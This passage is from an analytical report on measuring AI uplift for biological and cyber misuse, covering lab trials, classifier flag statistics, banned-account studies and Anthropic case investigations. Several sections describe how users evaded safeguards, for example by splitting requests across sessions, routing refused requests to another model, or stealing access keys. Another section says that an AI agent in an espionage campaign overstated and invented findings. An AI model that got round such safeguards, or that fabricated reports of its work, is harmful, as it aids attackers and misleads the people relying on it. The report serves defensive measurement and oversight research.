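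Molecular cloning seemed to fit the expectation better. Participants first had to choose pieces of DNA from a collection and decide how to join them, which they could do entirely on a computer, so the task should have suited a chatbot. In the AI arm, 60 people requested materials, and according to the original analysis, 56 of them requested the right ones. Only 12 made both plasmids correctly, which suggested that most people had failed at the lab work.

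Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a different explanation. Their team, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, compared the requests with participants' laboratory notebooks and chat transcripts. Many people had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination, and another four used the right pieces with the wrong joining method.

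That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench. Of these, 12 did, a success rate of 41% for the hands-on part, compared with 21% under the original count. In the transcripts, the models often gave incorrect advice, particularly when participants asked vague or incomplete questions. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

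The 41% success rate among people with a workable design may overstate how well the others would have done with one, because people who chose the right DNA may also have been better at hands-on lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether this is so. Still, 17 of the 29 people with a workable design failed, so hands-on skill remained a serious obstacle, even if it wasn't the only one.

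These counts cover only the AI arm, so they explain its failures but don't measure AI's effect. In the internet-only arm, 14 people completed the cloning task without a chatbot that could mislead them. The AI's mistakes may have cancelled out its help, or people without AI may have made just as many mistakes. The recount also weakens the evidence from one of the 21 steps at which the AI arm was ahead, because requesting the correct materials was less meaningful than it had seemed.

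Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make these mistakes and cope better with poor questions. By a rough calculation, if better advice had led all 60 people to start with a workable design and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have finished. That is 32% of the whole AI arm, compared with 18% of the internet-only arm. This is a high estimate of the AI's effect, because it assumes that everyone would follow the advice and that the people who chose wrongly were as good at bench work as the others. Only another trial could show whether the gain is real.

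Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), scientists at SecureBio, also question how much protection inexperience offers. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. This is an informed opinion based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not an experimental result. The cell-culture rates partly support it, but few novices in either arm completed the whole core sequence, even with a fully equipped laboratory and the work already divided into separate tasks.

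### Two smaller studies

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar but much smaller test by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. They recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and asked them to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. The work took three days. The researchers randomly assigned five people to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five to use the internet alone.

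On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI finished, compared with one of the five without. If AI had no effect, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time. Staff offered help to anyone in either group who got stuck, so the success rates don't show what novices could do without that help.

Romero-Severson and colleagues learned more from watching people work. In early sessions with a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, the model kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but users then complained that its long answers slowed them down. Although a written test would count a confident error like the red button as one wrong answer, *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the study, notes that it can waste hours in a laboratory and tempt people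 into unsafe improvisation.

The Los Alamos researchers concluded that uplift studies should focus more on how AI helps or hinders people and less on statistical significance. Observation can reveal problems that a success rate doesn't show, as it did in the SecureBio and RAND analysis. But an observer who sees a chatbot explain a step doesn't know whether the participant would have found the same explanation on YouTube without it.

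Anthropic ran an even smaller pilot in 2024, with eight people and basic laboratory procedures. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those without AI. Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many people had thought. But the tasks may have been too easy to show a difference.

Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that few or no people can complete without AI, although in Hong and colleagues' trial so few people finished in either arm that the main comparison provided little information. Scoring each stage helps. In the Los Alamos results, for example, the groups hardly differed on the first day (five of five against four of five), and most of the difference appeared on the second.

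### Are novices the right people to test?

Critics of the trial argue that novices are the wrong people to test. Some past attackers had advanced training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in chemistry and biology, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to a senior biodefence researcher. Experts ask better questions, notice wrong answers and already know how to use the equipment. AI may therefore help them with a specific problem long before it can guide a beginner through a whole project, and a company that waited for novices to succeed would act too late.

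The trial's null result is for undergraduates, which is a good reason not to treat it as a general finding about biological risk. It has almost no bearing on the virologist with her grant application. It is less clear that experts gain more than novices, because someone who can already do the work has less to learn. OpenAI's 2024 trial couldn't settle the question.

The critics also consider the laboratory rules unrealistic. Participants received an hourly wage and couldn't post questions on forums, email anyone or study at home. A real attacker could do all three, might be far more determined, and might use a modified model that anyone can download instead of a company's chatbot.

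The communication rules applied to both arms, so they don't make the comparison unfair, but they do change the baseline, possibly in AI's favour. If participants could have asked experienced biologists for help, the internet-only arm might have done better, leaving less for AI to add. Other conditions, such as the ready-made laboratory, made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The critics propose allowing every realistic source of help in both arms and giving AI to only one. That would give a better estimate of marginal risk, though researchers would have to track what outside helpers contributed and whether those helpers used AI.

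Novices were a practical starting point. Researchers can recruit them in large numbers and define them with a simple rule, whereas "expert" covers both a recent PhD and a professor with 20 years at the bench. The METR essay adds that success is harder to measure in expert trials, because novel research has no established protocol to check against, and that studying dangerous research demands closer supervision. It also says that people had disagreed widely about what novices could do without AI. The trial provided a baseline, and the result was well below what forecasters had expected.

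Novices also matter because there are so many of them. Suppose one person in a million wants to cause mass harm. A country of 300 million people would contain 300 such people, while a group of 200,000 biologists with PhDs would contain 0.2 on average. If each of them made one attempt, an expert's attempt would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed for the two groups to pose the same overall risk. Experts could have that large an advantage if a novice's chance is close to zero, and intent may not be spread evenly across the two groups. Still, with so many more novices, even a small absolute increase in their chance of success could matter.

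The critics suggest a crossover trial for experts, in which each person does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and half of them start with AI. That would control for the large differences in experience between participants. But the tasks would have to be different enough that nothing learned from the AI carried over, and similar enough in difficulty for the comparison to be fair.

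## Records of flagged conversations and banned accounts

Trials recruit volunteers, who rarely mean harm. AI companies have records of people using AI for their own projects, and some of those people do mean harm. But a conversation reaches a company's published figures only after several rounds of selection, and each round is more likely to include some kinds of user than others.

### From conversation to case study

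Classifiers, the AI models behind safety filters, make the first selection of conversations to flag. Under plans Anthropic described in October 2024, one set of classifiers would check requests and replies in real time. A cheap model would also scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one, and staff would handle the cases that needed human judgement. Classifiers select by subject and wording, so they are more likely to flag a virologist who names a pathogen in a grant application than an attacker who asks twenty harmless-looking questions. Anthropic reports that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian user, but that its safeguards were less consistent when the user split the work into smaller sessions.

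Reviewers then consider context. In the chikungunya case, the classifier had already blocked the requests, and Anthropic investigated further because its staff were worried about both the research and the military institute. This is a sensible use of investigators' time, but it means that military institutes will appear often in the files whether or not their researchers misuse AI more than other people do.

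The number of banned accounts is a poor measure of the number of dangerous people, partly because several people can share an account. One account in Anthropic's biological cases was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Investigators also look for related accounts. In a case about military drones, a single group had nine accounts and had used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work. The reason for a ban may also have little to do with the harm. Anthropic banned two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins because they were using Claude from regions where it isn't offered.

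Publication is the last round of selection. Anthropic says its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical misuse. Anyone who knows only those cases will probably overestimate what AI contributes to typical misuse.

Some activity never enters the records. A company can't see what people do with its competitors' models or with models they run on their own computers. It also doesn't store the conversations of some customers, an arrangement called zero data retention. Even when a company catches someone, it may see only part of the project. For example, a consultant used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models.

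Nobody knows how many misusers go undetected. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had to look across many requests over time to catch several attackers who were using a customer's compromised account or access key.

### Two thousand flags and ten misusers

Classifiers also flag harmless users, who far outnumber misusers. Suppose an AI company has 10 million users, 10 of whom are trying to misuse its model for biological harm. Its classifier flags 95% of the misusers. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 20,000 biologists among its users, whose ordinary work resembles misuse, and 0.01% of everyone else.

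| Group | Users | Share flagged | Expected flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misusers | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
| Biologists | 20,000 | 5% | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,979,990 | 0.01% | 998 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 0.02% | about 2,000 |

The chance that a flagged user is a misuser is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags:

9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000 + 998) ≈ 0.47%

This is a good classifier, since a flag raises the chance that someone is a misuser from one in a million to about one in 210. More than 99.5% of flagged users are still harmless because misusers are so rare. Catching every misuser would add only half a true flag on average. Cutting the error rate for biologists from 5% to 1% would remove 800 false flags, but fewer than 1% of the remaining flags would be true.

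In the example, biologists make up 0.2% of the users but receive half of the flags. None of the flagged biologists is a would-be attacker, but someone who saw only the flags might conclude that biology attracts such people.

A second review helps a lot if its mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's. If reviewers clear 99% of the harmless users and keep 90% of the misusers, about 30% of the remaining cases are real misuse. But work that a classifier flags as dangerous often looks dangerous to reviewers too. If they clear only 90% of the biologists, the share falls to 7%.

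Anthropic met an extreme version of this problem when it searched its own test records, which involved no outside users. It was looking for incidents in which models had reached the internet and affected outside parties. A first scan of roughly 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those, and the search found only the four incidents Anthropic already knew about, or one for every 2.3 million flags. The first scan was deliberately broad, which is reasonable when a machine does the second review, because human reviewers could not have read so many transcripts.

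Even a correct flag shows only that someone made a dangerous request. If the classifier blocked the reply, the user got nothing from it. If the model answered, the answer may have been wrong, or the user may have known it already. Successful help is more likely to have gone to people the classifier missed, who don't appear in the flagged records.

### Eleven months without filters

Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes an accidental gap in this process. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of flags, so Anthropic had to search the stored transcripts afterwards.

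It used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in every message that a person had sent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) gives the results, which break down as follows:

| Source | Transcripts flagged as high risk | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | 63% |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 32% |
| All other use | 62 | 5% |
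| Total | 1,197 | 100% |

About 95% of the flagged transcripts came from red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that its developer can fix the weakness. These people were either on Anthropic's own teams or had the job of making dangerous requests. Staff read a random 30 of these transcripts and all 62 of the others. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use.

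The red-teaming transcripts deserve more attention than a sample of 30. Anthropic acknowledges that, before April 2026, a threat actor could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Someone in that job could make dangerous requests without standing out. If 34 of the 378 transcripts had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed all of them about one time in 20.

Sonnet 5 may also have missed some dangerous transcripts. Anthropic could estimate how many by checking the transcripts from red-teaming exercises, where it knows the requests were dangerous. Flagging 378 of these transcripts would make Sonnet 5 a sensitive detector if there were 400 in total, but not if there were 4,000. Real misuse would still be harder to detect, because misusers have more reason than testers to hide the purpose of their requests.

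The review can't show that the classifiers were unnecessary. At the invented example's rate of one misuser per million users, a group of 50,000 would contain 0.05 misusers on average, so the review would most likely find none, with or without classifiers. Contractors also differ from the public because they are paid to do set tasks.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic reasons that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, is less sure, because someone stuck on a single problem might need only one good answer. Both Anthropic and thezvi are more worried about similar gaps that nobody has found yet.

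### Thirty days of state-linked research

The contractor review started with alarming text and mostly found harmless reasons for it. Anthropic's 30-day sweep, published in September 2026, started instead with activity linked to adversarial state institutions. Most of the roughly 35 research efforts it found were ordinary civilian science.

This sweep began with institutions, so it could pick up harmless work that a classifier would have ignored, which makes it more informative than a set of flagged conversations. But it could include only activity that Anthropic had linked to an institution. It would miss researchers who hid their affiliation well, and their work may differ from that of the others.

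To find out whether these institutions do more dual-use work than others, Anthropic would need to compare them with laboratories elsewhere that work in the same fields and use Claude about as much. Reviewers should judge each project without seeing the institution's name, since the same proposal may seem more sinister if they know it comes from a military institution.

Suppose that seven of the 35 efforts, or 20%, had notable dual-use potential. If reviewers found the same share at comparable laboratories in Canada and Japan, knowing the institution would not help predict dual-use potential once the field was known. If they found only three of 35 at those laboratories, chance could easily explain the difference, so Anthropic would need a sweep covering more than 30 days.

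Finding out whether Claude made the research more dangerous would require comparing research groups that used it with similar groups at the same institutions that didn't. The outcome would have to be measured outside the chat logs, such as by how long each group took to finish an experiment. Even then, the groups that get around Anthropic's regional blocks may be the most ambitious, which would make Claude look more useful than it was. Anthropic describes Claude's help in the dual-use cases as ranging from document curation to real research assistance, but this description doesn't show what the researchers would have managed alone.

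Anthropic concludes from its biological cases that state actors of concern are linked to significant dual-use research and routinely evade its access controls. It doesn't present the cases as evidence that Claude is bringing biological attacks closer. The evasion is weaker evidence of harmful intent than it sounds, because even a scientist studying crop yields would have to evade the regional block in a country where Anthropic offers no service. Getting around the biological classifier is more suspicious, but a vaccine researcher who keeps getting refusals also has a motive to do that.

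### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic has published a much larger sample for computer attacks. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected these accounts from a larger number banned in that period because the records were detailed enough to compare with MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques.

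They summarised each account's activity, picked out the techniques in the summary and matched them to the catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, the model's contribution to the requested harm, and the actual or potential impact.

The score adds these parts, whereas risk formulas often multiply them, so that a zero in any part makes the total zero. If an account scores 0.8 for threat, 0.9 for the model's contribution and 0 for impact, multiplying gives 0. Adding gives 1.7 out of 3, or 57 out of 100 if the parts count equally, which is above the study's average of 46.8. Adding makes sense for Guru and colleagues because they wanted to notice people who had built working malware but had not yet used it. It also means that a high score doesn't show that an attack happened. They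 describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not as predictions of success.

Most of the accounts had used Claude to prepare attacks. About two thirds had worked on malware, and 84% had sought ways to avoid detection. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised computer to others on the same network. Those accounts had an average risk score of 56.4, and Guru and colleagues found no better marker of a high-risk user than lateral movement. Their scores were higher partly because the scoring gives activities like lateral movement the most weight.

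They also found that technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the score (0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one). They conclude that the people who get the most from AI are not necessarily the most skilled. That may be right, but selection could also weaken the correlation. An unskilled user who asks for little is unlikely to attract a ban or leave a detailed record, so the unskilled users who remain in the sample will tend to be those who asked for a lot.

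The most striking result is a change over time. In the first half of the year, about 33% of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher, and in the second half 56% did. Guru and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations with greater ease, though they accept that better detection may have contributed. An invented example shows that detection could account for all of it:

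| | Low-risk misusers | Higher-risk misusers | Higher-risk share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active in each half-year | 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Banned and documented, first half | 280 | 140 | 33% |
| Banned and documented, second half | 180 | 230 | 56% |

Here the misusers themselves never change. The company just gets better at catching and documenting the higher-risk ones, and catches fewer of the others.

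Guru and colleagues have some evidence for a real shift. Between the two halves, requests typical of someone already inside a network became more common, including an 8.9% rise in account discovery, while tool-building fell by 12%. But improved detection of such requests would produce the same pattern, and so would better models, if the same people started giving Claude harder tasks once it could do them.

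The study found that the share of risky accounts rose within a selected sample, but the total number of attacks could have fallen at the same time. OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Escalate, Lowering Barriers for Hackers* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, overstates this finding when it describes the 832 accounts as revealing a surge in AI-assisted cyberattacks. The database carries a notice that its contents are not the OECD's official views.

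The study also can't show whether Claude helped attackers, hindered them or made no difference. All 832 accounts used Claude, so there is no comparison with attackers who worked without it. The records don't establish how often Claude's users succeeded either, because the sample leaves out those who escaped notice, and many of the records end before anyone could tell whether an attack worked.

The study is more useful as a record of what attackers ask for. Anthropic has used it to extend its detection to behaviour typical of the highest-risk accounts. Researchers could use it to choose tasks for uplift trials, so that the trials test the kinds of help attackers seek.

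### What providers could add

AI companies could make these records much more informative without naming any users. The simplest step would be to publish monthly counts of the people who used their models and of the conversations they scanned, flagged, reviewed and acted on. If bans double while the number of users triples, bans per user have fallen by a third. The contractor review is unusual in reporting most of these counts, from 133 million exchanges to the 92 transcripts that staff read.

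Companies could also estimate what share of misusers they catch by having testers imitate misusers every month, without telling the reviewers, and recording the share of testers detected. In the invented example, a company that knew it caught 14% of higher-risk misusers in the first half and 23% in the second would divide 140 by 0.14 and 230 by 0.23. Both give 1,000, so the apparent rise disappears. The accuracy of this correction would depend on how closely the testers imitated real misusers.

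Flagged users need a comparison group as well. For each flagged virologist, a company could pick several unflagged virologists who use the model about as often, and have reviewers read both groups' conversations without knowing who was flagged. If the flagged conversations looked much like the others, the flag would mostly be detecting virology. This comparison would test the flag, but measuring uplift would still require knowing what each person went on to do.

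The most valuable missing information is probably what users do after a refusal. They may give up, rephrase the request, switch to a weaker model, go to a competitor or finish the work unaided. Each outcome is some evidence of what would have happened without the refused answer. The answer was probably not essential if most people finish just as quickly after a refusal, but it may have been if they abandon the project.

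Comparing all refused users with all other users would be unfair, because the refused requests were more dangerous to begin with. A company could instead compare only borderline cases. Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score and blocks anything above 0.90. Requests that score 0.89 and 0.91 should be very similar, but only the first gets an answer. If projects just below the cutoff advance faster than projects just above it, the answers probably helped. The result would apply only to borderline requests, and it would be less reliable if users rephrased blocked requests until they scored below the cutoff.

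Following projects in this way requires companies to keep data, and customers have good reasons to object. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving toward keeping conversations with its most capable models for 30 days, so some customers who now have zero retention would lose it. Thirty days is long enough to connect the steps of a quick computer intrusion, but it would cover only about half of the eight-week laboratory trial, and biological research projects often last for years. To learn how those projects end, companies would need to keep records longer or work with people outside the company who can see the results.

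## Investigations of individual cases

After banning a suspected attacker, a company's investigators can study that person's project in much more detail than any count of accounts gives. They have the requests, the answers and the dates, and sometimes they learn what the person built. To find out whether the AI mattered, they can work through five questions:

1. What could the person already do?
2. What did the AI supply?
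3. Was it correct, and did the person use it?
4. Could the person have got equally good help elsewhere?
5. What happened when the AI refused, or when the person lost access?

Chat logs are most useful for answering the second question. The first and fourth usually require outside evidence, such as publications, earlier code or web searches. The third requires some trace of the finished work, and the fifth requires continued monitoring after the refusal or the ban.

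### Evidence of different strengths

Political scientists who study single events use a method called process tracing. They work out what evidence a suspected cause would have left at each step, then look for it. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) calls it a fundamental tool of qualitative analysis but says scholars often apply it without rigour.

Bennett (2014), in the Spring issue of *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, classifies evidence by what passing or failing a test would show about a hypothesis. Failing a hoop test rules the hypothesis out, but passing doesn't prove it. Passing a smoking-gun test comes close to proving it. The name refers to a murder suspect caught holding a recently fired gun, according to BetterEvaluation, a website about evaluation methods. A suspect without a gun may still be guilty, so failing this test only weakens the hypothesis.

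Suppose someone breaks into a company's network with a script, and investigators think he got the script's key step from a chatbot. One hoop test is whether the chatbot described the step before he ran the script. For a smoking gun, they could look for a distinctive mistake. If the chatbot named a setting that doesn't exist, and the same name appears in the script, he almost certainly copied it.

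Bennett's framework draws informally on Bayesian reasoning, which updates the odds of a hypothesis like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

The table uses invented chances and starts from a 50% belief that the script came from the chatbot.

| Test | Chance of passing if true | Chance of passing if false | Belief after passing | Belief after failing |
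|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: the answer came before the script | 95% | 50% | 66% | 9% |
| Smoking gun: the script repeats the invented name | 30% | 2% | 94% | 42% |

Investigators shouldn't multiply the odds again for each additional line of the same chat log, because the lines aren't independent evidence. Ideally, they would find evidence that both confirms their hypothesis and rules out the others, but BetterEvaluation notes that such evidence is rare.

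The invented name would nearly prove that the attacker used the chatbot, but it would not show that he needed it, since he may have been able to write the script himself. An older script in which he had already solved the same problem would nearly rule out that he needed the chatbot. A week of failed attempts with manuals and forums, followed by success minutes after the chatbot's answer, would strongly support the claim that he did.

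### Removing and restoring the suspected cause

Doctors who investigate drug side effects can test whether a reaction depends on the drug. If a patient gets a rash, they may stop the drug and see whether the rash clears, which they call a dechallenge. If it clears and then returns when the patient takes the drug again (a rechallenge), the evidence that the drug caused the rash is much stronger. The Naranjo scale, a questionnaire doctors have used since 1981, gives one point if the reaction improves after the dechallenge and two if it returns after the rechallenge.

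A rash that clears when a patient stops a drug and returns when the patient restarts it is stronger evidence that the drug caused it than a rash that only clears, because two well-timed changes are less likely to be a coincidence than one. If one in five unrelated rashes would clear in the week a patient stopped the drug, and one in twenty of those would return in the week of restarting, both would happen by chance in only one case in a hundred.

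A ban, a refusal, an outage or the retirement of a model can serve as a dechallenge for AI, much as stopping a drug can help show whether it caused a rash. But a person who loses access to a chatbot keeps the code it wrote and whatever he learned from it. His project may therefore continue at the same pace even if the chatbot was essential a month earlier.

Bans also tend to come when activity is at its peak, so it would often have slowed somewhat anyway. A ban may frighten people into stopping, which would look like dependence on the AI. And the company usually can no longer see the project once it closes the account. Restoring a suspected attacker's access to see what happens would be reckless, so investigators get rechallenge evidence mainly from people who regain access on their own.

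### Five biological cases

Anthropic published its five biological cases in September 2026. It does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Claude's contribution varied greatly from case to case.

Anthropic investigated the chikungunya case because of both the experiments and the military institute. Claude gave no help with the grant application, because the classifier blocked every exchange about it. The request had come through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, and the platform's developer had set it up to forward requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic hasn't said which model this was or whether it answered.

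Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, which is the closest any of the five cases comes to a dechallenge. The operator was back within days, the research continued, and Claude later gave editorial help with its written results. So the project didn't need Claude's help with the application. It is less clear whether the project needed AI at all, because the competitor's model may have replaced Claude, and when two models are interchangeable, removing one can fail to reveal the effect of either. Anthropic also doesn't report how fast the research moved before, during and after the ban.

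Claude gave the avian influenza researcher far more help. Over several weeks and thousands of messages, it helped with the scientific literature, study design, data analysis, interpreting experiments and writing. Anthropic still judged the uplift to be limited and mainly clerical.

That judgement depends heavily on which models the researcher used. Classifiers on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic says can't do expert-level biology. The argument is reasonable, but it infers the uplift from the models' general ability rather than from the researcher's progress. Anthropic also counts help with study design and ideas as "clerical", which is an odd word for it. An expert can benefit from a mediocre suggestion by seeing what is wrong with it. However, the thousands of messages show only that the researcher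 kept using Claude, and heavy use did not reliably indicate benefit in the laboratory trial.

The researcher moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic retired Sonnet 4. This change could have provided a small test. If the work slowed noticeably afterward, Sonnet 4 was probably contributing something that Haiku 4.5 couldn't, but Anthropic doesn't report whether it slowed.

The orthopoxvirus application involved the clearest scientific contribution. These viruses include the ones that cause smallpox and mpox. Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. The classifier didn't intervene, partly because the proposed work aimed to weaken the virus, but the same knowledge could help someone preserve or strengthen the functions involved.

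But a finished draft is an early step. Anthropic doesn't report whether the customer submitted the application, whether anyone funded it, or whether the hypothesis was any good. The application described a laboratory that already had high-containment facilities. If writing it without AI would have taken three weeks and the funder's decision takes another 26 weeks, Claude would have cut the time to a decision by about a tenth. The experiments could then take years. The saving would matter more to a laboratory with many ideas and too little time to write them up.

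The last two cases concern venoms and toxins. One researcher built an atlas of venom molecules and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding painkillers, antidepressants and other drugs. The other redesigned several toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports. Someone developing a weapon might ask for this, but so might a scientist protecting an unpublished discovery, so the request is only weak evidence about intent, and it has no bearing on uplift. The classifier blocked little of Claude's help in either case because it was meant to keep novices away from known weapons, not to restrict research on new compounds.

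### What outside experts made of them

*Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, by Volz, quotes two former US officials who reviewed the report before its release. Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, called the cases chilling examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, described them as real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly using AI to improve their chances of making dangerous pathogens.

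Both go further than Anthropic. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," but added that he found such research at a military institution concerning.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was more sceptical. He told Gounder that all the pathogens discussed are existing public health threats, so studying them isn't suspicious in itself, and that the US military also funds research on infectious diseases. He thought it was impossible to tell from the cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. To judge that, he would want to see the researchers' publications, the institution's affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme.

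The experts also interpreted the researchers' secrecy differently. NBC News, as quoted by Common Dreams, reported that Anthropic suspected the researchers in every case of having government or military ties in a banned country, hiding their location and identity, or both. Koblentz accepted that concealment can be a sign of a weapons programme. But he and an anonymous specialist in AI and biosecurity both told Gounder that legitimate scientists might also hide, just to get the tools their foreign colleagues have. A secret weapons programme would almost certainly hide too, so in process-tracing terms concealment is closer to a hoop test than to a smoking gun.

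Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, credited Anthropic with catching the attempts and publishing them. He worried that it did so voluntarily, since no US policy requires companies to test their models for such risks.

Nearly all of this debate is about the scientists' purpose. Neither supporters nor critics offer evidence of how much Claude advanced the research, and a finding of hostile intent wouldn't show this.

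Some news coverage blurred the difference between help Claude refused and help it gave. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company "blocked" the scientists, and McPhillips' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* uses the same word. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts, but Claude had already helped in four of the five cases. CBS News also writes that the cases provide "evidence of capability", a phrase Anthropic had used about laboratory-style evaluations of its models.

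### A rocket test that apparently failed

The case of a weapons group in northern Yemen offers more direct evidence that AI contributed to misuse. Anthropic found that the group was using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in place of human engineers to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group ran several copies at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

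The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the members returned to Claude to ask why. This is nearly conclusive evidence that they had used Claude's work, because people who had ignored it or thought it unimportant would have had little reason to turn to Claude so quickly.

The rocket case doesn't prove that the group needed Claude. According to Anthropic, the people in its weapons-development cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and they could have hired a programmer or adapted more open-source software themselves. The rocket's failure isn't strong evidence against uplift either. Nobody has publicly established whether the fault lay in Claude's code, the group's own work or the hardware, and early rocket tests often fail. If the group would otherwise have needed another year to reach its first test, Claude helped a great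 deal even though the rocket didn't work. But if Claude's code caused the failure, relying on it may have delayed the group.

Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests, so investigators could compare how quickly the group finished the parts of the project Claude helped with and the parts it refused. If the assisted parts took days and the refused parts took months, Claude probably sped up the work. The refused parts may also have been harder, so it would be best to compare tasks that an independent engineer considered equally difficult.

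The ban won't provide a clean test of what happens when Claude is withdrawn. The group had already built a set of simulation tools that runs offline without Claude, so it kept some of its capability after losing its accounts. In another of Anthropic's weapons cases, a researcher in China who was building targeting software also had a second AI model running on an internal network, which he still had after Anthropic banned him from Claude.

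### Intrusions carried out by AI agents

When an AI agent carries out a computer intrusion, its activity log is also a record of the attack, so investigators no longer have to guess whether somebody followed the AI's advice.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and giving approval.

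The estimate describes how the group divided its work between AI and people. It doesn't measure uplift, which depends on what the group would have achieved with its own staff. A group that hands 90% of its work to AI may attack many more organisations, or it may attack the same ones with fewer employees. This group was well resourced and relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools that other skilled attackers could also use. The percentage also depends on how one counts the work, since choosing a target takes a few minutes but may matter more than hours of scanning.

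The investigation did produce evidence about accuracy, which most case studies lack. Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, and the time this took should be subtracted from any time the AI saved them.

By September 2026, Anthropic had reported similar methods among criminals, activists and spies. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and demanding payment, stole login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. A Russian-speaking espionage operation had automated much of the maintenance of its hacking tools.

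The strongest evidence of uplift for a single person comes from a French-speaking activist who targeted 42 organisations linked to European politics and broke into at least 14. He and Claude developed a way to exploit a previously undocumented weakness in website software, tested it in the same session, and used it successfully against at least four sites. We therefore know what the AI supplied, that it worked and that he used it, but his earlier ability is less clear. He had built his own scanning tool, so he was probably not a beginner, but we don't know how many of the 14 he could have broken into alone.

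Some of the attackers stole AI access from other companies and used it in later attacks. One Russian-speaking criminal targeted about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but he never got it. His efforts suggest that he expected a better model to help him, but his expectation is weak evidence of how much it would have helped. Even people who had used AI in a laboratory for eight weeks seemed to misjudge how much it was helping them.

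### Speed, scale and depth

Anthropic assesses uplift in these cases by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. It is useful to separate these because AI can affect one without the others. For example, a criminal using AI might rob the same number of companies in half the time, or get deeper into each network in the usual time.

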